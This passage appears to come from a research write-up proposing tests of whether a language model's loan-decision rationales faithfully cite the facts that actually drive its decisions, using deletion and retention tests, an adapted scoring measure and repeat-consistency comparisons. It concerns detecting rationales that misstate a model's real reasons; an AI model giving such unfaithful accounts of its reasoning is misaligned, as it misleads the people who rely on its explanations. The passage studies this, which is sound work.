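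Even ten deletions may leave some redundant clues in place, because some transcripts have more than 250 sentences. In a loan application with a short list of facts, researchers could remove all the relevant ones. If they knew the decision rule, they could also check whether the rationale omitted any factors, which they can't find by deleting only the facts it cites.

The final score could adapt Cheah and colleagues' measure, which rewards a model for mentioning a factor if and only if it changes the decision. Their version records each effect as a yes or no. With repeated runs, the score could instead compare how often the rationales cite a fact with how much that fact changes the rejection rate. It would also need to give separate credit for citing a fact that the retention test shows is sufficient but redundant, or Lender R would again look unfaithful.

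The last step is to compare faithfulness with repeat consistency, using only applications on which the model makes the same decision in all 20 runs. This restriction would prevent unstable decisions from producing the kind of correlation found in the medical study. The comparison would also show how often faithful rationales are stable and how often unfaithful ones are, which are the two rates used in the Bayes' rule calculation.

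Those rates might not hold for other models. A rule learned in brief extra training could be easier or harder to report than one picked up gradually from billions of documents. Researchers could check this by repeating the comparison on a copy of the model without the extra training, using factors whose effects they had first established with paired applications.
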